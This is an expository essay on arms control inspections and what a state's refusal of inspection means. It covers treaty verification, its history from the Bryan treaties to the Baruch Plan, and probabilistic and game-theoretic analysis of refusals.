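# Inspection in Arms Control and Sanctions for Refusing It

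## How arms inspections work and what counts as refusing one

An arms control inspection is a visit by foreign or international officials to a factory, laboratory, military base or storage site to check whether a state is keeping a promise about weapons. Inspection is part of verification, the process by which the parties to an agreement judge whether the others are keeping it. Early arms treaties provided for neither. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, has no inspectors and no complaints procedure. Dorn and Scott (2000), in *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties*, found that its text relies only on a sense of national honour to make states keep their word.

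Since the Second World War, states have written inspections into treaties on nuclear material, chemical weapons and long-range missiles. No international police force can make a state admit inspectors, so they get in only if the state on whose territory they arrive (the inspected state) lets them. Negotiators of every such treaty therefore have to consider what happens when a state refuses entry and nobody outside can be certain what is there. Can other states penalise it for the refusal alone, or must they first prove what it was hiding?

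### The chain of steps

An arms inspection follows from an earlier obligation, such as a duty to destroy a stock of missiles. Sur (1994), in *Disarmament and Arms Limitation Obligations*, a volume from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, calls this the primary obligation and distinguishes it from a secondary one, the duty to accept verification and the consequences of failing it. A state can break the secondary obligation while honouring the primary one, for example by destroying all its missiles and then turning inspectors away from the empty silos.

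Next, the inspected state submits a declaration, which lists what it holds and where, to its treaty partner or an international inspectorate. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) receives declarations for nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) receives those for chemical arms. Governments generally keep these lists confidential among the parties. Dunworth (2019), in *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties*, a study of treaties on weapons of mass destruction, contrasts this with the newer agreements on landmines and cluster munitions, under which the information is public. During monitoring, the next step, the inspectorate or the other party collects data and checks the reports for gaps and contradictions.

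Someone then requests access. For a scheduled visit, the inspectorate gives notice. For a visit prompted by suspicion, the negotiators have to decide in advance who may raise the suspicion. *Compliance with Disarmament Obligations* (Lang, 1995) lists several possible initiators: the supervising body, a state that believes another is cheating, private individuals (in human rights law), and even the state that cannot comply, as under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. In arms control, the request usually comes from the inspectorate or another government, called the requesting state, which is often a rival.

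A state can block an inspection visit by refusing to let the team in. According to Lang, the inspected state must admit the team and help it do its work, unless it objects on a ground that the treaty recognises, such as national security. Inspectors count items, take samples, read records and write a report, but they do not usually rule on guilt. The report goes to a governing board of member states, such as the IAEA's Board of Governors or the OPCW's Executive Council, which decides whether to adopt a non-compliance finding, a formal decision that a state has broken its obligations. Lang had doubts about the larger bodies of this type because, when every party has a seat, the work resembles a diplomatic negotiation more than a judicial examination.

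Some governments dislike letting a board decide whether a party is complying with a treaty. According to Dorn and Scott, the United States insisted during the talks on the chemical weapons treaty that this question should not go to a vote. The IAEA's statute gives its Board the authority to decide, and the Board used it against Iraq in 1991 and North Korea in 1993. A treaty between two states usually has no board, so each side judges compliance for itself, and its judgement does not bind anyone else.

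The last stage is the response, which treaty texts cover in the least detail. Dunworth describes a series of escalating steps, starting with consultation and fact-finding and extending, in some treaties, to the loss of treaty privileges and to trade or arms embargoes. The highest step is action by the UN Security Council, which can respond to a threat to international peace whether or not the treaty mentions the Council. Outside the treaty, states may take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful steps meant to make another state resume its obligations. Dunworth gives the example of a dispute in which the United States stopped French planes from landing because it believed France had broken an agreement on air services. A tribunal upheld its right to do so in 1978. Dunworth is less sure that the right extends to arms control treaties.

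Dorn and Scott found that very few disarmament treaties name a specific penalty for any violation. A board can therefore make a sound finding without the treaty specifying what it should do next.

### Routine visits, challenge inspections and satellites

A routine inspection is a scheduled or quota-based visit to a site that the state has declared, and it requires no suspicion of a violation. Dorn and Scott recommend "baseline" visits of this sort to all parties alike, because singling out a suspect will bring complaints of discrimination. The weakness is that the state decides what to declare. Before the Gulf War of 1990–91, the IAEA inspected what Iraq had reported, and its system did not include searches of undeclared sites. Iraq meanwhile acquired and stored some 400 tonnes of unreported uranium.

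Negotiators devised the challenge inspection to close that gap. A state that suspects a violation can demand a visit at short notice, possibly to an undeclared site. This is a much more hostile act than a routine visit. In Dunworth's account, states see routine visits as a way to build confidence, whereas a challenge inspection arises from one party's direct allegation against another. Because the site may hold military or commercial secrets unrelated to the treaty, the inspected state can usually ask for managed access, meaning negotiated limits on what inspectors may see. It might cover a machine or open only some rooms, provided it finds another way to answer the inspectors' question. Managed access does not count as refusal, but a state that wants to refuse without saying so will often describe its conduct as managed access.

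States also monitor one another from a distance, using satellites, radar and other intelligence tools that diplomats call "national technical means". Lang counts remote sensing as a kind of inspection, but it differs legally from on-site inspection because a state does not need another's permission to photograph its territory from orbit. Some remote monitoring is international. The organisation behind the nuclear test ban treaty has a worldwide network of stations that detect vibrations and radioactive traces from explosions. Dunworth notes that national systems often take considerable resources to build and maintain, and that governments can politicise the results.

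A photograph can show trucks at a loading bay but not what is in them. Remote monitoring is good at raising suspicions but often poor at resolving them, which is why states bargain hard over the right to go inside. It can, however, document a refusal as it happens, such as trucks leaving by the back while inspectors wait at the front.

### The forms a refusal takes

A refusal is any act by which an inspected state denies, delays, sets conditions on or defeats the purpose of an inspection it has a duty to accept. Few governments admit to refusing. The plainest form is denying access outright, and even that tends to come with a legal argument. When North Korea kept IAEA inspectors out in the early 1990s, it gave a series of excuses and claimed to be in full compliance. Dorn and Scott judge the explanations "generally invalid".

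Delaying an inspection can serve the same purpose as refusing it, but less openly. In 2003 Iran put off for months an IAEA request to take samples at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran. By the time inspectors swabbed the surfaces in August, workers had refitted much of the building, though the samples still showed traces of enriched uranium. A state can also agree to an inspection but attach conditions. Iraq had a duty to give UN inspectors unconditional access, but in early 1998 it opened eight presidential compounds only after the UN Secretary-General agreed that diplomats would accompany the teams.

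A state can also obstruct an inspection by withholding travel papers. From 2021 Syria withheld a visa from the lead technical expert on the OPCW team checking its chemical declaration, and the team's consultations in Damascus stalled. Refusing a landing permit for the inspectors' aircraft has the same effect. Or the state may admit all the inspectors after it has cleared the site. IAEA inspectors reached Dair Alzour in the Syrian desert in June 2008, nine months after Israeli aircraft had destroyed a suspected reactor there. By then Syria had removed the rubble and put up a new building on the spot.

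The last form of refusal is to leave the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in January 2003, less than two weeks after it expelled the last IAEA inspectors. Strictly speaking, a state that has left no longer has a duty to admit inspectors. But leaving in the middle of an inquiry has the same result as refusing them entry, and Sur warns that it may also cause the whole system set up by the treaty to collapse.

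Some forms of refusal are easier to prove than others. A flat denial has a clear date and is usually made in a letter. If a visa never arrives, the cause might be obstruction or a slow consulate, and Sur concedes that telling an intentional violation from an unintentional one can be delicate. Unless the treaty sets a deadline after which delay counts as denial, the inspected state can stall for a very long time while claiming it is about to cooperate.

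### Procedural and merits triggers

Suppose a treaty bans a nerve agent and gives inspectors the right to enter any building with a day's notice. A neighbouring state reports drums going into a warehouse. The inspectors arrive with a valid request, but the guards turn them away, and the trade ministry says the building contains commercial secrets.

The penalty can be written as a merits trigger, a rule that applies only after a finding that the forbidden act took place. The accusers must then prove that the drums contain the nerve agent. According to Sur, any state enjoys a legal presumption of good faith, and whoever doubts it has to prove the violation. But the best evidence is inside the warehouse. The accusers have photographs and perhaps an intercepted call or a defector, and a governing board could reasonably find that too little. The board might draw an adverse inference, treating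 the refusal to show evidence as a reason to believe that the evidence is damaging. That would help the accusers, but they would still have to prove the presence of nerve agent.

The alternative is a procedural trigger, a rule that attaches a consequence to refusing inquiry, whether or not the suspected violation occurred. The board can apply it without knowing anything about the drums, but must establish that the duty of access covered this warehouse, that the inspectors gave proper notice, that the guards kept them out, and that no exception in the treaty excused the refusal. The inspectors are themselves witnesses to most of this.

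Six weeks later the state relents, and the inspectors find a swept concrete floor. Under the merits trigger, the board imposes no penalty because no violation has been proven. If it had already imposed one based on the photographs, it would now look foolish, and the next accusation would meet more doubt. Perhaps the ministry was telling the truth and the drums held paint, or perhaps the state used the six weeks to remove the evidence. Without further evidence, the merits trigger gives the same result in both cases, so a guilty state benefits from refusing entry until it has cleared the building.

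Under the procedural trigger, the breach occurred when the guards turned the team away, and the swept floor does not undo it. The rule's main drawback is that it penalises the state that had only paint as well as the state that moved the drums. A government protecting a legitimate secret could face an embargo, and a hostile neighbour could invent a suspicion to try to provoke a refusal. The fairness of a procedural trigger therefore depends on the conditions for requesting an inspection and how much room there is for managed access.

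It also leaves open how long the penalty should last. Sur separates sanctions, which punish an established breach of law, from measures, which are meant to get the law applied again. If the penalty for the barred warehouse is a measure, it ends when the inspectors are let in, whatever they find, but if it is a sanction it may continue, because the six weeks cannot be recovered.

The existing concept of a violation already covers obstructing inspections. Sur lists obstruction as a separate category from late declarations and breaches of the weapons ban itself, and Lang classes the duty to grant access as procedural, distinct from substantive duties. However, most treaties do not state a consequence for breaching the duty to grant access.

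### Where there is no door to open

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but gives no one a right to inspect. A state that bars foreign officials from a laboratory therefore breaks no duty of access, so a rule that penalizes states for refusing inspection would not apply. A party that suspects a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council under Article VI. The UN Secretary-General has a separate mechanism for investigating alleged use of biological weapons, but it does not cover a hidden stockpile that no one has used.

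Negotiators worked in the later 1990s on a legally binding protocol to strengthen the convention, but the talks stopped in 2001. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalogue for Congress, lists the American rejection of a verification protocol among the events that led some to question the country's commitment to arms control. The parties put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they set up a working group that decides by consensus. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from Geneva, the United States raised questions in August about the words "legally binding", and India wanted any verification arrangement to apply equally to all parties.

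By the end of that session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The agreed text includes almost all the sub-paragraphs on verification, but these set out what future discussions of verification might cover and do not give inspectors the right to enter a laboratory. The group has five negotiating days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before it reports to a review conference in 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) leaves open whether the progress in August was enough to finish on time.

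### The main regimes

Two other treaties provide for inspections that cannot currently take place. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the US Senate rejected in 1999, has still not entered into force. The United States and Russia extended New START, their 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, for five years in 2021. According to the Congressional Research Service, Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending its participation. The extension expired in 2026.

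| Regime | Who may inspect | May the state refuse? | Legal status, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards (NPT and IAEA agreements) | IAEA inspectors | No, for routine visits; special inspections beyond the usual sites need the state's agreement, though the Board can call for urgent action | In force; NPT since 1970 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | OPCW inspectors; any party may request a challenge inspection | No; managed access allowed | In force since 1997 |
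| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Inspectors of the treaty organisation, at a party's request and with its Executive Council's approval | No; managed access allowed | Not in force; monitoring stations already operate |
| New START | US and Russian inspectors, at each other's declared sites | No, while the treaty was in operation | Expired February 2026 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nobody | No duty of access exists | In force since 1975 |

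## Early plans to punish the refusal of inquiry, 1913–1946

The procedural trigger is older than weapons inspection. Diplomats first developed it for disputes between governments over borders, debts and the treatment of foreigners, when few treaties provided for inspectors. A state could refuse an inquiry into the dispute, or it could refuse arbitration, in which a neutral panel hears both sides and issues a binding decision, called the award. Governments seldom agreed about who was right, but several statesmen thought governments might still agree to act against whichever side refused to let the dispute be examined.

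### Waiting a year before fighting

William Jennings Bryan, US secretary of state from 1913 to 1915, wanted governments to pause before going to war. He negotiated a series of nearly identical treaties, each between the United States and one other country. The Commoner's *Progress of the Peace Treaties*, an interview that Bryan's own newspaper printed in 1914, lists about twenty that the president had sent to the Senate by late July. The treaties with Portugal (US State Department, *Treaty Series No. 600*, 1914) and Britain (UK Treaty Series, *Treaty between the United Kingdom and the United States of America*, 1914) match almost word for word.

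Under both, any dispute that diplomacy had failed to settle went to a commission of five. Each government named one member from its own country and one from a third country, and the two governments together chose the fifth. The commission had a year to report, and neither side could declare war or begin hostilities before it reported. The parties also promised to give the commission all the facilities it needed, a duty much like the later one to admit inspectors.

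Bryan deliberately left each side free to do as it liked after the report. According to The Commoner, this freedom was necessary to make the investigations cover all questions. A government that would never let foreigners decide a matter of national honour could still let them report on it.

Neither treaty contained a penalty. A government that withheld its papers, or attacked in the third month, broke its word, and the other side could decide how to respond. The treaties also left open whether the other side had to keep waiting for a report that obstruction had made impossible.

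As late as January 1989, the United States invoked its Bryan treaty with Chile over the 1976 killing in Washington of Orlando Letelier, a Chilean exile, and Ronni Moffitt, as the two countries recorded in their *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Republic of Chile*. The two governments settled the commission's task in 1990, after an elected president had replaced General Pinochet, and the United Nations' *Dispute concerning responsibility for the deaths of Letelier and Moffitt* (1992) contains the commission's decision. Chile's government cooperated with the inquiry, so the case is poor evidence of how the treaties would work against an unwilling government.

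### Force against the state that will not submit its case

An American pressure group, the League to Enforce Peace, added the missing penalty in 1915. Former president William Howard Taft, Harvard's president A. Lawrence Lowell and others founded it in Philadelphia on 17 June, according to the Harvard Crimson's 1915 report *Would From League of Powerful Nations*. Under their plan, the members of a future league would immediately use their joint economic and military force against any member that went to war before submitting its dispute for settlement.

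According to American Foreign Relations' *Internationalism*, the group did not recommend force against a state that rejected a decision or recommendation. A country could submit its case, lose, and then attack without facing the joint army. Supporters of this kind of plan accepted the limit because they doubted that nations agreed enough about international law to enforce judgments on one another. Securing a delay required much less agreement. In Britain, the Fabian Society, a socialist group, went further and proposed that states cut off mail, shipping, loans and debt payments to any country that defied an international court.

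### What set off sanctions under the Covenant

The League of Nations, which began work in 1920, combined the two approaches. Its founding treaty, the Covenant, was the first part of the Treaty of Versailles. Article 12 required members to submit any dispute likely to cause a rupture to arbitration or to an inquiry by the League's Council, a small body in which the great powers had permanent seats. Members could not go to war until three months after the award or the Council's report. Article 13 required them to carry out awards and not to attack a member that complied with one. Article 14 provided for a permanent international court.

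Article 15 governed disputes that went to the Council. If everyone on the Council except the disputants agreed on a report, no member could go to war with a party that complied with it. If they disagreed, the disputants could fight once the three months had passed. The Council could make no recommendation on a matter that international law left to one state's domestic jurisdiction.

Article 16 of the League Covenant imposed sanctions on a member that resorted to war in disregard of Articles 12, 13 or 15. The other members had to cut off trade, finance and personal contact with it, and the Council would recommend what armed forces each should contribute. A member that refused both arbitration and the Council's inquiry but did not go to war broke Article 12 without triggering these sanctions, though the League could expel it for the breach.

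Using Article 16 also required someone to declare that the breach had happened. *Economic Sanctions and International Security*, a 1925 law review article, describes a 1921 argument over who should decide this. The Czechoslovak foreign minister, Edvard Beneš, wanted the Council alone to decide, while the Dutch delegate insisted that each state must judge for itself. The Dutch view prevailed, and the Council kept only the power to give an opinion and recommend a plan. The paper also lists three crises in which the League came close to using Article 16 but did not. The first was in 1921, when Yugoslav troops crossed into Albania and the British prime minister called for the Council to meet.

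### The Geneva Protocol of 1924

By 1924 governments were telling the League that they could not reduce their armies without a promise of help against attack. Such a promise was of little use unless the League could determine who the attacker was. A draft treaty of 1923 had left this to the Council's discretion, and many governments objected to giving the Council so much discretion. In Geneva in September 1924, the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, proposed arbitration as the test. His French counterpart, Édouard Herriot, concluded the next day that the aggressor would be the party that refused arbitration.

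Within a month, delegates had turned the idea into the League of Nations' *Protocol for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes*, known as the Geneva Protocol (a separate treaty from the 1925 protocol on chemical weapons). Its signatories gave up war except to resist aggression or with the League's agreement. In return, nearly every dispute would reach a final decision. If the Council could not reconcile the parties, either could demand arbitration. If neither did, the Council could decide the matter by unanimous vote, but had to appoint arbitrators if it was divided. This removed the Covenant's permission to go to war when the Council's report was not unanimous.

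Article 7 barred the parties to a dispute from mobilising or enlarging their forces while it was pending. If one complained that the other was doing so, the Council could arrange investigations inside the countries concerned, and the signatories promised "every facility" for them. Article 8, a precursor of the challenge inspection, provided for a similar procedure when any signatory complained that another was preparing for war.

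*The Geneva Protocol* (Miller, 1925), a legal study by an American who had helped draft the Covenant, reprints the British delegates' account of the negotiations. In an earlier draft, Beneš had proposed international control commissions of civilian and military experts to watch for mobilisation. Other delegates objected that this gave the Council or the court too much power to interfere and resembled a "super-State". Italy then opposed a permanent body of investigators, and the final text let the Council arrange each inquiry as needed.

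Article 7 had no separate penalty for keeping the investigators out. If the investigators established that a state had broken the ban on war preparations, the Council would order it to stop. If the state carried on, the Council would declare it guilty and decide on measures. A government that stopped the investigators at the border broke its promise to cooperate, but it could prevent the finding that the later steps depended on. Miller thought the Council's measures under this article would probably go no further than warnings, advice and publicity.

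Article 10 of the Protocol contained its procedural test, which applied only after hostilities had begun. If two states quarrelled over a river port, one refused the other's request for arbitration, and their troops started shooting, the state that had refused was presumed to be the aggressor. Nobody had to decide who owned the port or which soldier fired first. The presumption stood unless the Council unanimously rejected it, not counting the disputants' votes.

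Under the Covenant, the unanimity rule normally let a single government block a Council finding, but here it let a single government keep the presumption in force. The later Iran agreement worked similarly, with sanctions returning unless a vote stopped them. Once the presumption held, the Council had to call on the signatories to apply sanctions.

The test depended partly on the merits of the dispute, because the same presumption applied to a state that had gone through arbitration and then defied the award, though the arbitrators would already have judged those merits. The presumption also applied to a state that had broken the interim measures under Article 7. A state that ignored an award without fighting faced milder treatment. The Council would press it to comply and could then propose economic sanctions. Beneš and the Greek delegate Nicolas Politis explained in the official report,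 which Miller also reprints, that they had not found it possible to use force against a state that was not using force.

If no presumption applied and the Council could not agree at once on the aggressor, it had to order an armistice and could set the terms by a two-thirds majority. Any belligerent that refused or broke the armistice became the aggressor.

### The argument for a visible test

Beneš and Politis argued that a presumption drawn from public conduct avoided two problems with having the Council vote on guilt. If the vote had to be unanimous, one stubborn or dishonest member could deprive an attacked country of help. If a majority sufficed, a state might have to join a costly campaign while it still doubted who was guilty. With the presumption, they said, the Council had nothing to vote on once the facts were established.

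The usual alternative was to reconstruct how the fighting had started, which often failed. After Greek troops entered Bulgaria in October 1925, a League commission could not determine which of two soldiers had fired first. *The Concept of Aggression in International Law* (Wright, 1935) cites this finding and traces the arbitration test back to Thucydides, who wrote that the law forbids attacking someone who offers arbitration. The commission still found Greece in breach of the Covenant because it could establish that Greek forces had occupied Bulgarian territory. An outside body could sometimes determine responsibility for a later, visible act even when it could not establish how the fighting began.

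An unofficial American group proposed a stricter, almost purely procedural version of the test. The group, which included the Columbia University historian James T. Shotwell and Miller himself, circulated its proposals in Geneva that summer. Under its draft, a state could accuse another of aggression, or of preparing for it, before the permanent court. The accused then had four days to accept the court's jurisdiction. If it refused or did not reply, the draft classed it as an aggressor, even if no war had begun.

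Other signatories could cut off trade with a state that had been "adjudged an aggressor", but they did not have to, and each would decide whether to use force based on its own interests. The draft did not specify whether missing the deadline was enough to make a state an adjudged aggressor or whether the court still had to rule.

Shotwell's group also proposed inspection in a separate resolution. A League commission would check members' reports on their armaments and could travel anywhere in a member's territory. Members would have to provide the necessary facilities, but the draft set no penalty for refusing. The same set of papers thus contained both parts of a procedural trigger for inspections, but the group did not connect them.

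### Objections to the Protocol

Miller's main criticism was that the presumption depended on facts the parties would dispute. In 1923, the Italian fleet bombarded the Greek island of Corfu after unknown killers murdered Italian officers in Greece. Miller thought it at least debatable whether hostilities had broken out. A state accused of refusing arbitration could reply that the matter was domestic, or that a tribunal had already decided it. Except for the interim measures, the Protocol had no procedure for settling such questions, and the Council had to act immediately. By contrast, an earlier international inquiry, into a Russian attack on British fishing boats, had sat for more than two months.

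Beneš and Politis had written in their report that the aggressor would be clear from the facts. Miller objected that there would always be at least two views of the facts, and he seems to have been right, since even under the Protocol's test somebody had to judge whether there had been a refusal. Miller expected the Council to rely on the armistice instead. Its terms would be public, and a state that rejected them would be defying a demand the Council had just made.

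States with grievances about their borders complained instead that a country that had lost land in 1919 could neither win it back through arbitration nor fight for it. The official report excluded from compulsory arbitration any dispute that aimed to revise existing treaties or take territory from a signatory. Beneš and Politis left this exclusion out of the treaty text because they thought it obvious that arbitration could not apply to such claims. The Covenant allowed the League's Assembly to advise members to reconsider outdated treaties, but not to make them do so. The complaint had merit, because penalising a state for refusing a procedure is harder to justify when the procedure cannot give that state what it is asking for.

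Japan objected to the draft's treatment of domestic questions. The United States had passed a law that May shutting out Japanese immigrants, and other countries had similar restrictions. If a state complained to the League about such a law, the permanent court might rule that immigration was a domestic matter, and the arbitrators would then have to stop. Under the draft, a state that then went to war was automatically presumed to be the aggressor. Japan wanted to delete that clause. Under the compromise, the presumption did not apply if the state had first brought the question to the Council or Assembly for discussion.

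Beneš and Politis defended the change as a last chance for conciliation before a state was "in despair driven to war". They insisted that such a war would still be aggression, though the Council would have to establish that itself. Miller thought the distinction too fine to matter, since the state would still have broken its promise not to fight, and in practice he expected the Council to order an armistice either way.

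The remaining dispute was over how much the signatories were promising. Article 11 required each of them to cooperate "loyally and effectively" against an aggressor, as far as its geography and armaments allowed. The British delegates maintained that this added nothing to Article 16 of the Covenant. Beneš said, more precisely, that a state could judge how to carry out its obligation but no longer whether it had one. Miller agreed that this was a large change, because the Covenant had only let the Council recommend military contributions. Even so, the Protocol had no sanction for a signatory that failed to help.

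### Why it never entered into force

The Protocol needed ratification by at least three of the four permanent Council members (Britain, France, Italy and Japan) and by ten other League members. Even then, it would take effect only after a disarmament conference, planned for June 1925, adopted a plan to reduce armaments. If the states did not carry out that plan in time, the Council would declare the Protocol void. When Miller wrote, sixteen states had signed and only Czechoslovakia had ratified.

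MacDonald's government fell in November 1924, and in March 1925 its Conservative successor told the League that Britain would not accept the Protocol. Because the United States was outside the League, British ministers feared that the Royal Navy might have to enforce a boycott against American trade. The self-governing dominions also disliked an open-ended duty to intervene in Europe. Britain's refusal ended the plan, and the disarmament conference did not meet until 1932.

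The test survived in a narrower form. According to Wright, it reappeared in the Locarno treaty of October 1925, which covered Germany's western borders. The League also acted on a version of it during the war between Bolivia and Paraguay over the Chaco region. In November 1934 the Assembly issued a report on settling the war, which Bolivia accepted and Paraguay rejected. Because of these responses, a League commission recommended in January 1935 that the arms embargo on Bolivia be lifted, which the press described as branding Paraguay the aggressor. Paraguay gave notice the next month that it was leaving the League.

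### The right to investigate Germany

The Treaty of Versailles gave the League a much more direct right to inspect one country, Germany. At first, Allied officers supervised disarmament in Germany itself. Under Article 213, Germany also agreed to cooperate fully with any investigation the League's Council considered necessary, for as long as the treaty remained in force. The Council could order an investigation by majority vote, so a single member friendly to Germany could not block it.

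Article 213 did not state what would happen if Germany refused an investigation, but the Allies had other means of pressure because their troops occupied the Rhineland. The Allies kept troops in the Cologne zone beyond January 1925, when they had been due to leave, because they judged that Germany had not met its disarmament obligations. This was a penalty for violating those obligations rather than for refusing inspection. The Allied inspectors withdrew in 1927, and the League Council never ordered an investigation of Germany under Article 213. In March 1935 Hitler announced that Germany was rearming. The Council condemned the announcement, but an inspection could have added little to what Germany had already admitted.

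### The Baruch Plan

The atomic bomb revived the idea of punishing obstruction, this time with inspectors at the centre. On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for nuclear control to a new United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage all nuclear activities that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. Baruch wanted the agreement to fix penalties in advance for offences that included possessing an atomic bomb illegally, seizing one of the authority's plants and wilfully interfering with the authority's work.

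The last of these was a procedural offence that included barring the authority's inspectors. Unlike the test in the Geneva Protocol, it applied even if no war had broken out. The word "wilful" still left room for dispute, since a government could blame an accident or a local official. Baruch left the penalties for the nations to agree on.

Baruch was more definite about voting. The UN Charter gave each of the five permanent members of the Security Council, including the United States and the Soviet Union, a veto over enforcement action. Baruch insisted that no veto should protect a state that broke its promise not to use atomic energy for destructive purposes. He presented this as an exception for atomic weapons only.

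The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a proposal to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months. Baruch's plan would have let the United States keep its bombs until the control system was working. Moscow also objected that the authority would interfere in its economy and infringe its sovereignty. Above all, it refused to give up the veto, which protected it in an organisation where the United States could usually count on a majority. In December the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, conceded that the veto need not apply to the daily work of inspectors, but he kept it for the Security Council's decisions, including any decision to punish.

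The commission approved a report based on the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposal then stalled in the Security Council. Dean Acheson, who had overseen an earlier American draft without such penalties, thought Baruch's addition a mistake. He believed Soviet leaders could only see the promise of swift punishment as an attempt to turn the United Nations into an alliance against them. Removing the veto would have made it legal to punish a great power for obstructing inspectors, but carrying out the punishment might still have led to war.

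## What a refusal proves and what penalty would deter it

The Geneva Protocol treated refusal as evidence of aggression, while Baruch wanted to punish it as an offence in itself. Simple arithmetic helps negotiators who follow the Protocol to measure how strongly a refusal points to guilt, and helps those who follow Baruch to work out how large a penalty would deter a cheat.

### How far a refusal should raise suspicion

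Bayes' theorem is the rule of probability for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. Let v be the probability of a violation before the refusal, a the share of violators that refuse inspection, and b the share of compliant states that refuse. After a refusal, the probability of a violation is:

(v × a) ÷ (v × a + (1 − v) × b)

Suppose that v is 10 per cent, and that 80 per cent of violators refuse inspection but 20 per cent of compliant states also do. In 1,000 such cases, the 100 violators produce 80 refusals and the 900 compliant states produce 180. Violators therefore account for 80 of the 260 refusals, or about 31 per cent. In this example, a refusal roughly triples the probability that a state is violating the agreement, but more than two-thirds of the states that refuse are compliant.

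Suppose instead that only 2 per cent of compliant states refuse, while violators behave as before. Compliant states then produce 18 refusals instead of 180, and the probability that a refusing state is in violation rises to about 82 per cent. These rates are invented, since there have been too few arms inspections to estimate real ones, but the example shows that the weight of a refusal as evidence depends heavily on how often compliant states refuse.

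The same calculation is quicker in odds. The odds of a violation start at 1 to 9, and the refusal multiplies them by a ÷ b, which is 4 in the first example and 40 in the second. If a hostile neighbour demands a tour of a command bunker, nearly every state will refuse, so a ÷ b is close to 1 and the refusal reveals almost nothing. If an international team asks to swab a wall in a declared factory, few honest states will object, so a refusal is much stronger evidence of a violation.

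Governments can also draw different conclusions from the same refusal because they started with different suspicions. A rival that put the chance of a violation at 50 per cent would raise it to 80 per cent on the first set of rates. A friendly government that started at 1 per cent would reach only 29 per cent, even on the second, more incriminating set. Both could be reasoning correctly, which helps explain why boards of member states divide over evidence that every member has seen.

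### The argument that silence condemns

Some economists have argued that a refusal should count for much more than this. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published versions of the argument that anyone with good news will reveal it, so listeners should assume the worst about anyone who stays silent. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He may withhold any of them or describe them vaguely, but he may not lie. The buyer assumes that he withholds only very unfavourable facts, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

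Applied to arms, the argument works by elimination. Imagine five states that hold zero, one, two, three and four tonnes of a banned chemical, and each wants outsiders to think its stock is small. If all five refuse inspection, outsiders assume each holds the average, two tonnes. The states with zero and one tonne therefore do better by accepting inspection. The average among the other three is now three tonnes, so the state with two accepts as well. The average of the last two is then three and a half, so the state with three also accepts. Only the state with four tonnes still refuses, and outsiders can work out how much it has.

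One premise of Milgrom's argument is that the salesman cannot misreport, either because a demonstration would expose him or because the law forbids false advertising. Inspections come fairly close to meeting this condition when the inspectors choose the rooms and take their own samples, but they fall short if the state has had time to empty the building.

Outsiders must also be able to tell that a government is withholding something. They can easily see a locked gate, but not a building they don't know about. Sometimes a government has nothing to show because it lost its records or never kept any. If outsiders cannot tell missing records from hidden ones, they cannot treat silence as a confession, and some guilty states will benefit from the doubt.

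Even where disclosure is easy, people do not always assume the worst when someone withholds information. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a laboratory game in which a sender could disclose information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders revealed favourable information and hid unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback, and senders' beliefs about receivers were accurate on average. Arms inspectors and their governments get little feedback of this kind, because refusals are rare and the truth may take years to emerge.

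Milgrom assumes that disclosure costs nothing and that the salesman always wants the buyer to think well of the product. Both assumptions are harder to defend when the silent party is a state.

### Why a compliant state might refuse

Opening a military site can reveal weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because its own stocks of war material had run down. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) reports that the Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks were dangerously low, which was acceptable only while other countries did not know it. Ministers also feared that France would lose faith in Britain's Locarno promise to defend it against Germany. Britain therefore had a strong motive to refuse inspections even though it was hiding a shortage of arms rather than an excess.

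A government may also fear that inspection will help an enemy choose targets. Coe and Vaynman say this is why Iraq obstructed visits to presidential palaces in years when it no longer held banned weapons. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and a tour of his residences would have shown how his guards protected him.

Commercial secrets matter most where civilian industry uses the same equipment as a weapons programme. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how this overlap affects arms control, since states want to restrain the military use of a technology without losing its civilian value. A fermenter, for example, may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, as a War on the Rocks article points out. During talks on Biological Weapons Convention inspections, some in business and defence feared that inspectors would learn things useful to competitors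 or attackers, according to *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (International Group on Global Security, 2007).

Concern for prestige can be enough reason to refuse inspection. Coe and Vaynman report that in the 1980s the Soviet leadership concluded that its generals were resisting inspection largely to hide waste and incompetence. Exposure would have embarrassed the army without weakening the country much.

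Lastly, a state might refuse inspection because it wants others to believe that it has weapons it lacks. The best-known supposed example is Iraq, whose behaviour many writers have explained as a bluff to deter Iran. Coe and Vaynman reject that account and cite research by Gregory Koblentz, who found no evidence for it and a good deal against it.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

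Coe and Vaynman use the risks of disclosure to explain more generally why states so seldom agree to limit arms. In their model, one state might arm in secret and another watches it. In each round, the watching state offers to settle their dispute. The other state then decides whether to allow monitoring, and after that whether to invest in weapons. If it refuses monitoring, the watching state has only its own spies and satellites. If it allows monitoring, the watching state is more likely to catch it arming, but may also learn things that would help in a war.

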